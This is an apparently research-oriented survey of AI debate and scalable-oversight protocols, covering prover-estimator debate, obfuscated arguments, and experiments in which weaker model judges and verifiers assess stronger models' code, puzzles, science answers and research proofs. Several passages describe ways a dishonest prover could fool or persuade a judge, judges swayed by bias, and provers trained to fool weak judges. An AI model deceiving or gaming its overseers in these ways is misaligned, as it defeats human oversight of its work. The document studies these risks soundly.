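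The RSA example shows why an obfuscated argument no longer helps the prover. Suppose the prover divides all numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a prime factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but suppose both players consider each range equally likely to be the one. The estimator gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If a judge could settle the matter at this point, the prover would be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 points each time (the difference between 90% and 100%), and wrong one time in ten, losing 0.9 points. On average it would gain nothing. It could do better only by knowing which range contains the factor, and an honest estimator no longer has to know this to win.

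Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a form of completeness and a form of soundness for this game. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a minimum score against any estimator if it can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only a small error in the probability of the main claim. Soundness means that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score low without using much more computing power than the prover. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol remains safe when the prover's argument is delicate or obfuscated.

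The soundness result holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong. It also proves only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. Researchers have begun to test whether it does on language models. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so the prover has to split its claim into a few parts at a time.

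This design, like the 2018 one, needs two sides of about equal ability, as Irving confirmed in a reply to a reader of the 2025 post. It therefore doesn't suit a weak verifier questioning a strong prover.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its definition of stability, on which the main theorem depends. Three additional authors helped correct the error in a July 2026 version. The original definition limited the error in each sub-claim's probability given how the earlier sub-claims had turned out, while the corrected one limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability.

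Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three sub-claims are true. All three are true, but the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. If these doubts are independent, the main claim has a 2.8% chance of being false. But the estimator could instead model the sub-claims as failing only in pairs, with a 5% chance for each of the three possible pairs. Each sub-claim still has a 10% chance of being false, but the main claim now has a 15% chance. The original definition did not cover doubts linked in this way.

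### Why a correct proof can lose

Suppose the prover has a correct 200-step proof that depends on every step. A dishonest estimator claims that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each step a 99.5% chance of being true and the theorem a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent, and each step's estimate is off by only half a percentage point, but the theorem's is off by 100 points. The honest prover can point to any step and say that 99.5% is too low, but it gains almost nothing by doing so.

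An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated proof of a false theorem. The protocol avoids accepting the false theorem by not accepting the true one either. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes noted that the stability condition rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct, and that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Barnes had always seen the main difficulty as telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

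*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how much harder an unstable argument makes a debate. It measures stability using fractional block sensitivity, a number from complexity theory. This number is n for an argument with n steps that must all be true, and 4 for a claim that depends on a majority of many pieces of evidence, two thirds of which support it.

Their example of the second kind is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding a lie, and one who checks ten has about a 95% chance. For the proof with one bad step in 200, the chance with ten checks was 5%. If the prover had claimed the support of only 50 papers,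 one lie would be enough to change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues turn this into a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim and says which sub-claims are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random for the next round, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. The opponent doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one has a guarantee for every individual question.

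Splitting a proof into a tree doesn't make it more stable. If the prover divides the 200 steps into halves, each division has a sensitivity of only 2, because both halves must be right. But the sensitivities multiply across levels, and reaching single steps takes eight levels, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of 256. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if steps can be checked only by having them judged. For the 200-step proof, their formula implies that any procedure that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the proof is correct or not, must have at least 180 steps judged.

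Reading every step of a 200-step proof seems acceptable, since a language model can do it quickly, so it should not sample just ten. Doubly-efficient debate spares the judge this reading, but the opponent still has to do it. The main difficulty arises when each line of a proof leaves out a long argument needed to justify it. If each of the 200 lines needs another 200 to justify it, there are 40,000 steps to check.

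Several proofs of the same theorem would not necessarily help either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could make an unstable argument stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. But every proof of a false theorem contains an error. Three 200-step proofs would have at least three bad steps among 600, and a random question would be no more likely to hit one than with one proof. The benefit comes from the proofs being independent, because an honest prover is unlikely to make three unrelated mistakes that all support the same false theorem. The protocol can't check that they are independent, and a dishonest prover could build all three around the same false idea.

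Long deductive proofs in English therefore can't meet the stability condition in any useful sense, unless something other than the protocol makes their errors easier to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat mathematical proofs as a standard example of arguments that depend precisely on every part. They suggest future protocols might require formal proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on noisy evidence.

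A verifier may also be able to use what the prover understands. In the 2025 comments, Barnes pointed out that the honest proof in the RSA example differs from the list of empty ranges in more than length. Someone who knows the relevant mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof is right, so they would know where to look for an error, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the ranges. If a verifier could establish that a prover has this kind of understanding, it could put more trust in a long proof that the prover defends.

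*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, describes a possible test for a prover that claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of a large number. The opponent secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the prover about the product. If the copy says a range contains no factor when the opponent knows it does, the opponent has caught the prover making claims it can't support. This works only for problems where the opponent can prepare a question that looks like the real ones but has an answer hidden from the prover. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that the opponent can't prepare such a question.

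A rough equivalent for proofs would be to put an error into one of the prover's own steps and ask a fresh copy of the prover whether the step is correct. If the copy misses many planted errors, we have little reason to trust the prover's assurances about the other steps. Catching them all is a useful test to pass, although the errors a verifier thinks to plant may be easier to spot than natural ones.

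## Experiments in which a separate judge hears the debate

Researchers have models argue about questions with known answers and count how often the judge ends up right. These experiments measure whether a real critic will notice a real error and whether a weaker judge will believe the critic, neither of which a theorem about debate can establish.

### Hidden stories and visible problems

The best-known early success was reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. They could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotes that were genuine. Model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88%, 78%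 and 60% of the time. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

Much of the gain probably came from the debaters supplying facts that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The judge of a mathematical argument, however, can read the whole argument, so the difficulty is seeing what is wrong with it.

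*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks of this second kind, such as mathematics, code and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers, the weak baseline described earlier. It had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse with debate than without it. But when the stronger model chose which answer to defend and chose the wrong one, judges noticed much more often after a debate than after consultancy.

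Both studies used models that are now long out of date. They left open whether a critic adds anything when the judge can already see the evidence.

### Code and puzzles in full view

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues returned to this question with stronger models. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Hidden tests show whether a program is right, and puzzle answers are compared with the correct grid.

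The prover wrote a solution, and a second copy of the same model acted as critic and stated whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the consultancy condition, the prover defended the same solution without a critic. The debate is less adversarial than the 2018 proposal because the critic can agree with the solution if it finds nothing wrong.

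Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because, when most answers are right, plain accuracy gives a high score to a judge that accepts nearly everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The score for right answers is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of right answers the judge accepted and e is the number of mistakes it made on all answers, right and wrong. The score for wrong answers uses the same formula, except that c is the number of wrong answers the judge rejected.

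The reported percentages make it possible to recover the counts for one pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles. After consultancy, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 74 of the 75 right answers and 22 of the 45 wrong ones. Its F1 scores were 0.87 for right answers and 0.67 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.77. After debate, it accepted all 75 right answers and only 10 wrong ones, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.91, a gain of 14.0 points before rounding.

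The table gives this gain for all five pairs, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Prover and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
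| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Plain accuracy also rose by about 7 to 11 points in the first three pairs, so the judge saying no more often doesn't explain these gains in macro-F1. Saying no more often can raise macro-F1 somewhat, even when done at random.

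In those pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers, while false rejections hardly changed. But even where debate helped, the judges still accepted between a fifth and almost half of the wrong answers. The Gemini judge accepted 49% of wrong answers after consultancy and 22% after debate. The share fell from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge and from 70% to 47% for the Opus judge.

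Consultancy also makes some judges accept more wrong answers than they would if they read the answer alone. Claude Opus 4.5 falsely accepted 16.0% of all answers when it saw only the solution, 27.7% after the prover had defended it, and 18.5% after a full debate. Debate did not lower this judge's false acceptances below the solution-only rate, but it reduced false rejections from 21.0% of answers to 0.8%.

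### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check instead of repeating it.

One of the programming problems illustrates both conditions. It asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes (the number of nodes at or below each node) add up to a given total. The prover's program rejected totals below n. On its own, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is directly below the root. For three nodes this is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so totals of 3 and 4 are impossible, but the program did not reject them. The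 judge rederived the bound, tried a new case and rejected the program.

On one problem given to the gpt-oss pair, the judge ignored a correct objection from the critic. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the answer should be 1, and the critic named exactly this input. The judge then wrote a table that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

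The first condition is stricter than requiring the critic's model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, which people often give as the reason debate should work. All five pairs met that weaker requirement, but in the two that failed, the judge reading the answer alone was already about as good a checker as the critic, so it had nothing to gain from the debate.

Even in the three successful pairs, the judge was only about as accurate after the debate as the critic had been at the start. If Elasky and colleagues had taken the critic's opening position as the verdict, the error rates would have been about 9%, 22% and 11% for the Gemini, Opus and large Qwen pairs. The judges' error rates after debate were 8%, 19% and 12%. Similar error rates don't prove that the critic and judge were wrong about the same answers, but they do raise the question of why a judge is needed. The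 usual answer is that a critic may be dishonest, so someone trustworthy has to decide. These experiments didn't test that, since the critics had no reason to lie.

The gain also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the critic, the gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they kept the small judge but gave it a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points, which they consider the more dependable figure for this pair. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Macro-F1 after debate stayed between 83 and 85 in all four setups, so the gain varied mainly because the consultancy score did. The critic seems to bring different judges up to about the same level, so a judge already near that level gains little.

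Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Adding a second consultant that worked independently made no detectable difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. In the failed pairs, both conditions failed together, so we can't tell which matters more. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two conditions from those of general ability. Claude Opus read the transcripts to label how often judges checked, and no human reviewed its labels. Labelling errors probably can't explain a drop as large as 82% to 31%, but they may explain the smaller differences.

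### Letting the debaters change their minds

The debaters in that study could choose a position but not abandon it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that gave different answers to an expert-level question looked for the source of their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then read the exchange. Judges were right 62.1% of the time. After a standard debate, in which each model had to defend its first answer, they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

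This result counts against forcing a model to defend a position it no longer holds. It is weaker evidence about errors that both models share, because Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two models initially disagreed and at least one was right. The prover and critic will sometimes make the same mistake, and the judge in this design tends to approve whatever they agree on. The method also assumes honest participants. A dishonest prover could try to persuade the critic to accept a false claim, and if it succeeded, the judge would see them agree.

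### Whether further rounds help

A debate could consist of just a solution, one critique and a verdict. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, nothing after the critic's opening made a measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of answers. The older studies found similar results. In the study by Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse after that. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, though they said this might change once models are trained for debate.

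Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a more favourable view of extra rounds in July 2026. It used best-of-N selection, a cheap substitute for training in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one the judge rates highest. As N grows, this selects more strongly for answers the judge rates highly, whether or not they are correct. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. A weaker model judged the exchanges, and the main measure was how often the selected solution was correct.

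On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic raised approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding the prover's rebuttal raised accuracy further. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier set, selection helped even without a critic, and a rebuttal again helped further. On theorems in Lean, a critique helped, but adding a rebuttal made the judge more approving and the selected proofs worse. Giving the prover extra thinking time equal in length to the critique and rebuttal worked less well than debate on the code and the puzzles, but better than debate on the Lean theorems.

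The two findings can both be true, because Elasky and colleagues tested the judge on ordinary answers, while Arcadia Alignment tested it on answers selected for their high scores from the judge. Suppose a prover writes 20 solutions, ten right and ten wrong. After one critique, the judge classifies 19 of them correctly but gives its highest score to a wrong one. Its error rate is only 5%, but a program that keeps the highest-scoring solution will pick the wrong one. If another round corrects that score, the judge's accuracy rises by only five percentage points, but the program now picks a right solution. In the first study, rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts, which would be consistent with an effect like this.

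The critics also behaved differently. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack every solution and could not concede, so a correct solution always drew a false objection that a rebuttal could answer. The critics in the other study could agree, and on the puzzles they objected to a correct answer in fewer than 2% of cases, so rebuttals had few false objections to answer.

Some of the apparent benefit of a longer debate may come from asking the judge many times, because Arcadia Alignment's scores draw on many critiques of each solution. A follow-up analysis posted beneath the study found that averaging over more critiques and rebuttals helped a great deal, while picking the strongest ones helped very little, except on code with rebuttals.

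Deciding between these explanations would require using the same problems, models and judge for both kinds of test. The judge would rule with and without rebuttals, both on randomly chosen solutions and on solutions selected to win under the format being tested. The format without rebuttals would get extra critiques so that both formats used the same number of model calls, and the critic would be free to agree in only half of the runs. If rebuttals reduced false acceptances only among the selected solutions, selection would explain the disagreement. If rebuttals made no difference when the number of model calls was equal, averaging would be the better explanation.

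The nearest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs on mathematics problems. A rebuttal did not help with their usual judge. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the prover learned to fool it sooner, and a critique helped, while a critique with a rebuttal helped more. This fits the idea that extra rounds help when there is strong pressure to please a judge that is easy to fool.

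Such pressure can arise without training. A mathematician who asks a model for a hundred proofs and keeps the one the checker rates highest creates it, and so does a system that revises a proof until the checker finds no more faults. For a single proof that nobody has selected, one good critique looks like the better use of computing time.

Questions from the judge have also had mixed results. In the 2024 reading experiments, human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript, and the model judges did worse. A preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect. But under consultancy, where no opponent raised objections, further rounds of questions made judges in the reading experiments more accurate, because consultants with the wrong answer became less convincing as they went on. Consultancy is the condition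 most like a verifier questioning a single prover, though the judge lacked the text and was asking for facts.

### What sways the judge

Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, favoured answers based on their position in the transcript, and were too confident. The judges also sometimes believed quotes that the program had marked as unverified, despite instructions to ignore them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a debater's presentation can also sway human judges, whichever side is right.

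Word limits and swapping the order of the answers reduce some of these biases. A judge that accepts a calculation because it looks concrete is harder to deal with. Arcadia Alignment includes a critique of a program that used a wrong formula for a random walk on a tree. In the smallest disputed case, a walker starts at a central point with two neighbours and moves to a random neighbour at each step until it has visited both. The formula gives an average of 6 steps. The critic asserted that the right value is 4, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the program was correct dropped to zero. The estimate was 59% after a different critique of the same program, which had not found a failing case.

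The right value is 5. The walker's first step reaches one neighbour and its second returns to the centre. Reaching the other neighbour from there takes 3 more steps on average, because each attempt succeeds with probability one half and a failed attempt uses two steps going out and back. The formula was therefore wrong and the verdict right, but the critic's number was also wrong. This judge had to answer in a single word, without working anything out, so a false number used against a correct formula would presumably have persuaded it just as easily.

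Telling the judge to be sceptical does not always help. Elasky and colleagues' original prompt told judges to distrust the prover's defence and look for a concrete input on which the program fails. In one case, the prover and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, claiming that it mishandled the start of a list, although the line before the one the judge objected to prevents that error. Removing the sceptical instructions improved the Qwen judge's scores under consultancy but lowered the gpt-oss judge's, partly because the gpt-oss judge then formatted its verdicts badly. Anyone using a judge therefore has to test the prompt on that particular model.

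### From code and puzzles to proofs

Debate suits programming problems because one failing input refutes a program, and the judge can trace that input in a few lines. A wrong cell in a puzzle's grid works the same way. So do some errors in proofs, such as a false lemma with a small counterexample, and the results on code should carry over reasonably well to these. When the proof of a true theorem has a gap, the judge has nothing to trace and must understand why the step doesn't follow, which is closer to what the weaker judges failed to do.

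These experiments also differ in scoring, since an answer counts as right if it passes the tests or matches the grid, however the prover arrived at it. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics with final answers out of their main study because in pilot debates the grade did not always match the quality of the reasoning. In one, the prover had to find the largest possible value of a ratio and asserted, without a proper argument, that a sequence decreasing in equal steps achieves it. The critic repeated the assertion and then checked the arithmetic. The final number was correct, so scoring against an answer key would count the critic's approval as a success, but someone who needs a proof would count it as an error because the critic accepted an unproven step that the answer depended on.

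Arcadia Alignment's study used Lean theorems, which look closer to proofs, but its judge had to predict whether Lean would accept a piece of code, something Lean itself can check. The harm from rebuttals in that study may come from the difficulty of guessing how a program behaves, and it is weak evidence about arguments in English.

Mistakes in the answer key are another obstacle. Elasky and colleagues found at least one flaw in the description or tests of 57% of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark. In their earlier experiments on the uncorrected tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they read the answer alone. The researchers attribute this to the faulty tasks. Labels for proofs in English come from human graders or other models, so a study of debate about proofs could easily have a similar problem.

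The method for predicting whether a critic will help transfers to other tasks better than the specific numbers do. Before relying on a critic, one can take proofs whose status is known, compare the critic's error rate with that of the judge alone, and read the judge's output to see whether it works through the objections. The comparison should count missed errors separately from false alarms, because a judge can check an objection but has no particular step to look at when the critic raises none. On these short programs and puzzles, the critics agreed with between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the pair, and a long proof gives a critic many more places to miss an error.

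## Experiments in which the verifier gives the verdict

In the experiments with a separate judge, critics agreed with many of the wrong answers, so the judge heard no objection to them. When the verifier decides, any error it misses goes uncaught. Researchers have measured how often verifiers miss errors in answers to science questions, competition answers and research proofs, and how often they reject correct work. In several experiments, rejecting correct work is the more common mistake.

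### Deliberation on science questions

Sedoc and colleagues ran their deliberation protocol on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They report coverage and precision for each pair of models. Coverage is the share of questions on which the verifier accepted an answer that the prover had never changed. Precision is the share of those accepted answers that were right. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, precision was 84.2% at 77% coverage. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, precision was 97.6% at 43% coverage.

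Converting the percentages back to numbers of questions shows how each verifier treated right and wrong answers. "Withheld" means the answer did not receive high confidence.

| Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 46 (52%) | 24 of 152 (16%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, stricter prompt | 13 of 40 (33%) | 42 of 158 (27%) |
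| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 44 (5%) | 71 of 154 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 3 of 11 (27%) | 78 of 187 (42%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 4 of 14 (29%) | 40 of 184 (22%) |

With the standard prompt, Haiku accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Precision still reached 84.2%, largely because Sonnet was right on 77% of the questions to begin with. GPT-5.4-mini accepted almost no wrong answers, but it withheld nearly half of the right ones. Both Gemini pairs reached 97.3% precision, which is less impressive than it sounds because more than 90% of Gemini's final answers were right anyway.

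Sedoc and colleagues argue that a verifier with little knowledge of chemistry can catch a flawed derivation by asking how one step follows from the last. In chemistry, GPT-5.4-mini as verifier accepted only 15 of 93 answers, and all 15 were right. Fifteen answers picked at random would have included about six wrong ones, so the verifier did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But it failed to accept 42 other right answers, so much of its accuracy on the answers it accepted came from accepting so few.

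In the single-response version, Sonnet played both roles and had to issue at least one challenge. Precision stayed at 83.9% and the share of wrong answers accepted hardly changed, at 48%, but the share of right answers withheld doubled to 33%. In this comparison, then, using a second model helped mainly by reducing unfounded doubts.

All these figures depend on how strict the verifier is. In a second set of runs, apparently with the same Sonnet and Haiku pair, Sedoc and colleagues measured 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage, compared with the earlier 84.2% at 77%. Another run could differ substantially from both.

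### When the verifier is out of its depth

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, was much harder for these models. With Sonnet as reasoner and Haiku as verifier, 15.2% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 22.3% of the others, so acceptance was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not assess. Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet as verifier did only slightly better, with 41.4% of accepted answers correct, compared with 37.1% of the others.

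With the strongest pair, GPT-5.5 as reasoner and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the verdict again helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the rest. On the 89 mathematics questions, accepted answers were right 76.7% of the time and the rest 27.6%, one of the widest gaps in any subject, but the verifier still accepted 14 of the 35 wrong answers.

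Sedoc and colleagues describe the loss of the gap as a warning that requires no answer key. This seems mistaken, because calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were right. One would have to test a verifier on solved problems of similar difficulty before trusting it on open ones.

### Comparison with a simple vote

A simple alternative to questioning is to ask the same model eight times and trust only the answers on which all eight attempts agree. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet's eight attempts agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The stricter deliberation covered 65% of the questions, and 89.9% of those answers were right. The vote did slightly better on both measures but used eight model calls, compared with about six for deliberation.

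The two methods make partly different mistakes. The stricter Haiku did not accept eight of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong, but it also did not accept 27 of the 130 that were right. Requiring both unanimity and acceptance left 107 questions, with 96.3% of the answers right.

This kind of vote has no obvious equivalent for proofs. Every attempt to prove a given theorem ends with the same conclusion, so agreement on the conclusion doesn't show that any of the proofs is correct, and eight different arguments can't be compared by matching answer letters. Whoever checks a proof has to examine the argument itself, which is a reason to want questioning to work.

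The scores on these science questions are weak evidence that it does. As with the code and puzzles, a right answer counts as a success however the prover reached it. When the chosen option is wrong, the argument for it must contain an error for the verifier to find. The experiment therefore tests whether a verifier notices a wrong conclusion, but hardly tests whether it notices a gap in the argument for a true one, which is the harder problem with proofs.

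### Twenty-one research proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, from June 2026, tests verifiers on proofs for problems from First Proof, the set of ten research problems that OpenAI's model also attempted. Experts had already determined that 11 of the proofs were valid and 10 were invalid. Most of the valid ones came from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent.

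GPT-5.4 checked the proofs in four ways, with three runs of each. A catch counted only if the model also identified a step that was actually wrong. The table gives averages over the runs.

| How the model checked | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
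| Every step written out in full | 8 | 10 |

The last method is the step-level system described earlier, which requires support for every step and may report a flaw only when it can show one. It caught all ten invalid proofs, compared with about eight when the model read each proof as a whole, but it also rejected three valid ones. It gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21, the same as plain sentence-by-sentence reading, because it caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one.

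Ten invalid proofs are far too few to show that a method misses nothing. A verifier that overlooks one invalid proof in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Repeated runs add little evidence because they use the same proofs, several of which answer the same problem. Leakage may also have affected the results, since solutions and expert comments were already on the internet. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly after a single request to find flaws or gaps, and the paper suggests that it had seen the material before.

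### The assumption nobody wrote down

One of the proofs the verifier rejected addresses the seventh problem, which concerns certain subgroups of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists in this area assume that such a group is linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, but the general definition doesn't require this. The verifier detected this difference and did not add the assumption itself. Without the assumption, part of the proof was unsupported, so the verifier rejected the whole proof.

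In a follow-up run, the verifier received the missing assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, and this time it accepted the proof. Before accepting it, the verifier called one step flawed because a source it had found online stated a similar formula differently, but it withdrew the objection after looking again. Because the verifier received both the assumption and the sketch, the run doesn't show that the assumption alone would have been enough. This limitation matters for open problems, where the person checking a proof has no reference solution to provide.

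The other two refused proofs, both for the tenth problem, divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix that is described in the problem as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, as in the 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the division is not always possible. Experts assume that the matrices arising in this setting have positive diagonals.

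The benchmark counts all three as false rejections, but a careful referee might well have raised the same points and asked for an extra sentence. This verifier had no prover to question, but in a dialogue it could have asked, for example, "do you assume that the group is linear?" and received a one-line reply. These cases therefore seem to favour dialogue over one-way review, although the experiment did not test dialogue.

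The most notable error the verifier caught was in another Aletheia proof for the seventh problem. The proof used the Euler characteristic, which for a solid shape is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If one finite space covers another twice, so that two points lie above each point below, the upper space has two copies of every corner, edge and face, and its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The proof applied this rule to infinite spaces, where it does not hold in general. All three simpler methods accepted the proof in every run.

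The paper then tested the same error ten more times, in a shortened version of the proof. The verifier rejected the false step nine times and once marked it valid without examining it. One reason the verifier gave for rejecting the step was that the step contradicted earlier statements, but it was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction. The verdict was right, but the verifier might reject a valid proof for the same reason.

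### One objection or three confirmations

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, found that reading a proof several times and taking a majority vote has almost no effect, because a subtle error may be visible in only a few readings, which the others outvote. They instead reject the proof if any one reading turns up an error.

If each reading has an independent 30% chance of finding a certain error, a majority of seven readings will find it only about 13% of the time, but at least one will find it 92% of the time. Rejecting on a single failed check also produces more false alarms.

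The most efficient version checks the whole proof first, then each half, then smaller pieces, and stops as soon as it finds an error. The reviewer always sees the full proof. On competition problems, most models caught a larger share of flawed proofs this way but rejected slightly more valid ones. Weaker models improved more at catching flaws but also rejected more valid proofs. On a third dataset, of university-level problems, GPT-5 produced the labels using the same method, so the gains there partly measure agreement with GPT-5.

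Huang and colleagues also read some of the supposed false rejections on a set of proofs graded by people. Of 20 rejections by GPT-5, they judged that nine were based on a critical error the graders had missed, nine were based on a minor issue, and two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, they judged 13 of 15 baseless. These judgments call for some caution because the reviewers were assessing their own method. Still, the large contrast between the models suggests that a strong verifier's disagreement with the official grade is worth checking.

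AEGIS-D, a system of five reviewers, accepts an answer only if at least three of them report that the evidence supports it, not merely that they found nothing wrong. Sun, Xu and colleagues tested it in *When Wrong Answers Look Right* on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems at the level of the hardest mathematics competitions. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *VeRA* about what appears to be the same experiment. The reviewers are five copies of GPT-5.2 with different instructions. For example, one checks the algebra, another whether the theorems apply, and a third the boundary cases. All five exchange arguments for up to five rounds, and each must carry out a new check in every round.

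A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 of the 137 wrong answers, while AEGIS-D accepted 3.0. AEGIS-D also rejected fewer of the 58 right answers, 21.0 compared with 27.7, so the improvement did not come simply from stricter judging. The share of accepted answers that were right rose from 55.1% to 92.5%. AEGIS-D used up to 25 calls per answer, and the single judge used one. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to repeated checking and most of the rest to the evidence rule and the different roles.

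AEGIS-D still refused more than a third of the right answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute these refusals to solutions that were hard to check, mistaken objections by the reviewers, and mixed evidence. As in the step-level study, there was no prover to answer mistaken objections.

### Capping the number of valid proofs lost

Whether a refusal matters depends on what the check is for. Sun and colleagues want clean data for training and testing models, so losing an answer matters much less to them than keeping a wrong one. A mathematician searching for a proof of an open problem may have thousands of candidates and perhaps one good one, and a check that refuses the good one defeats the purpose of the search.

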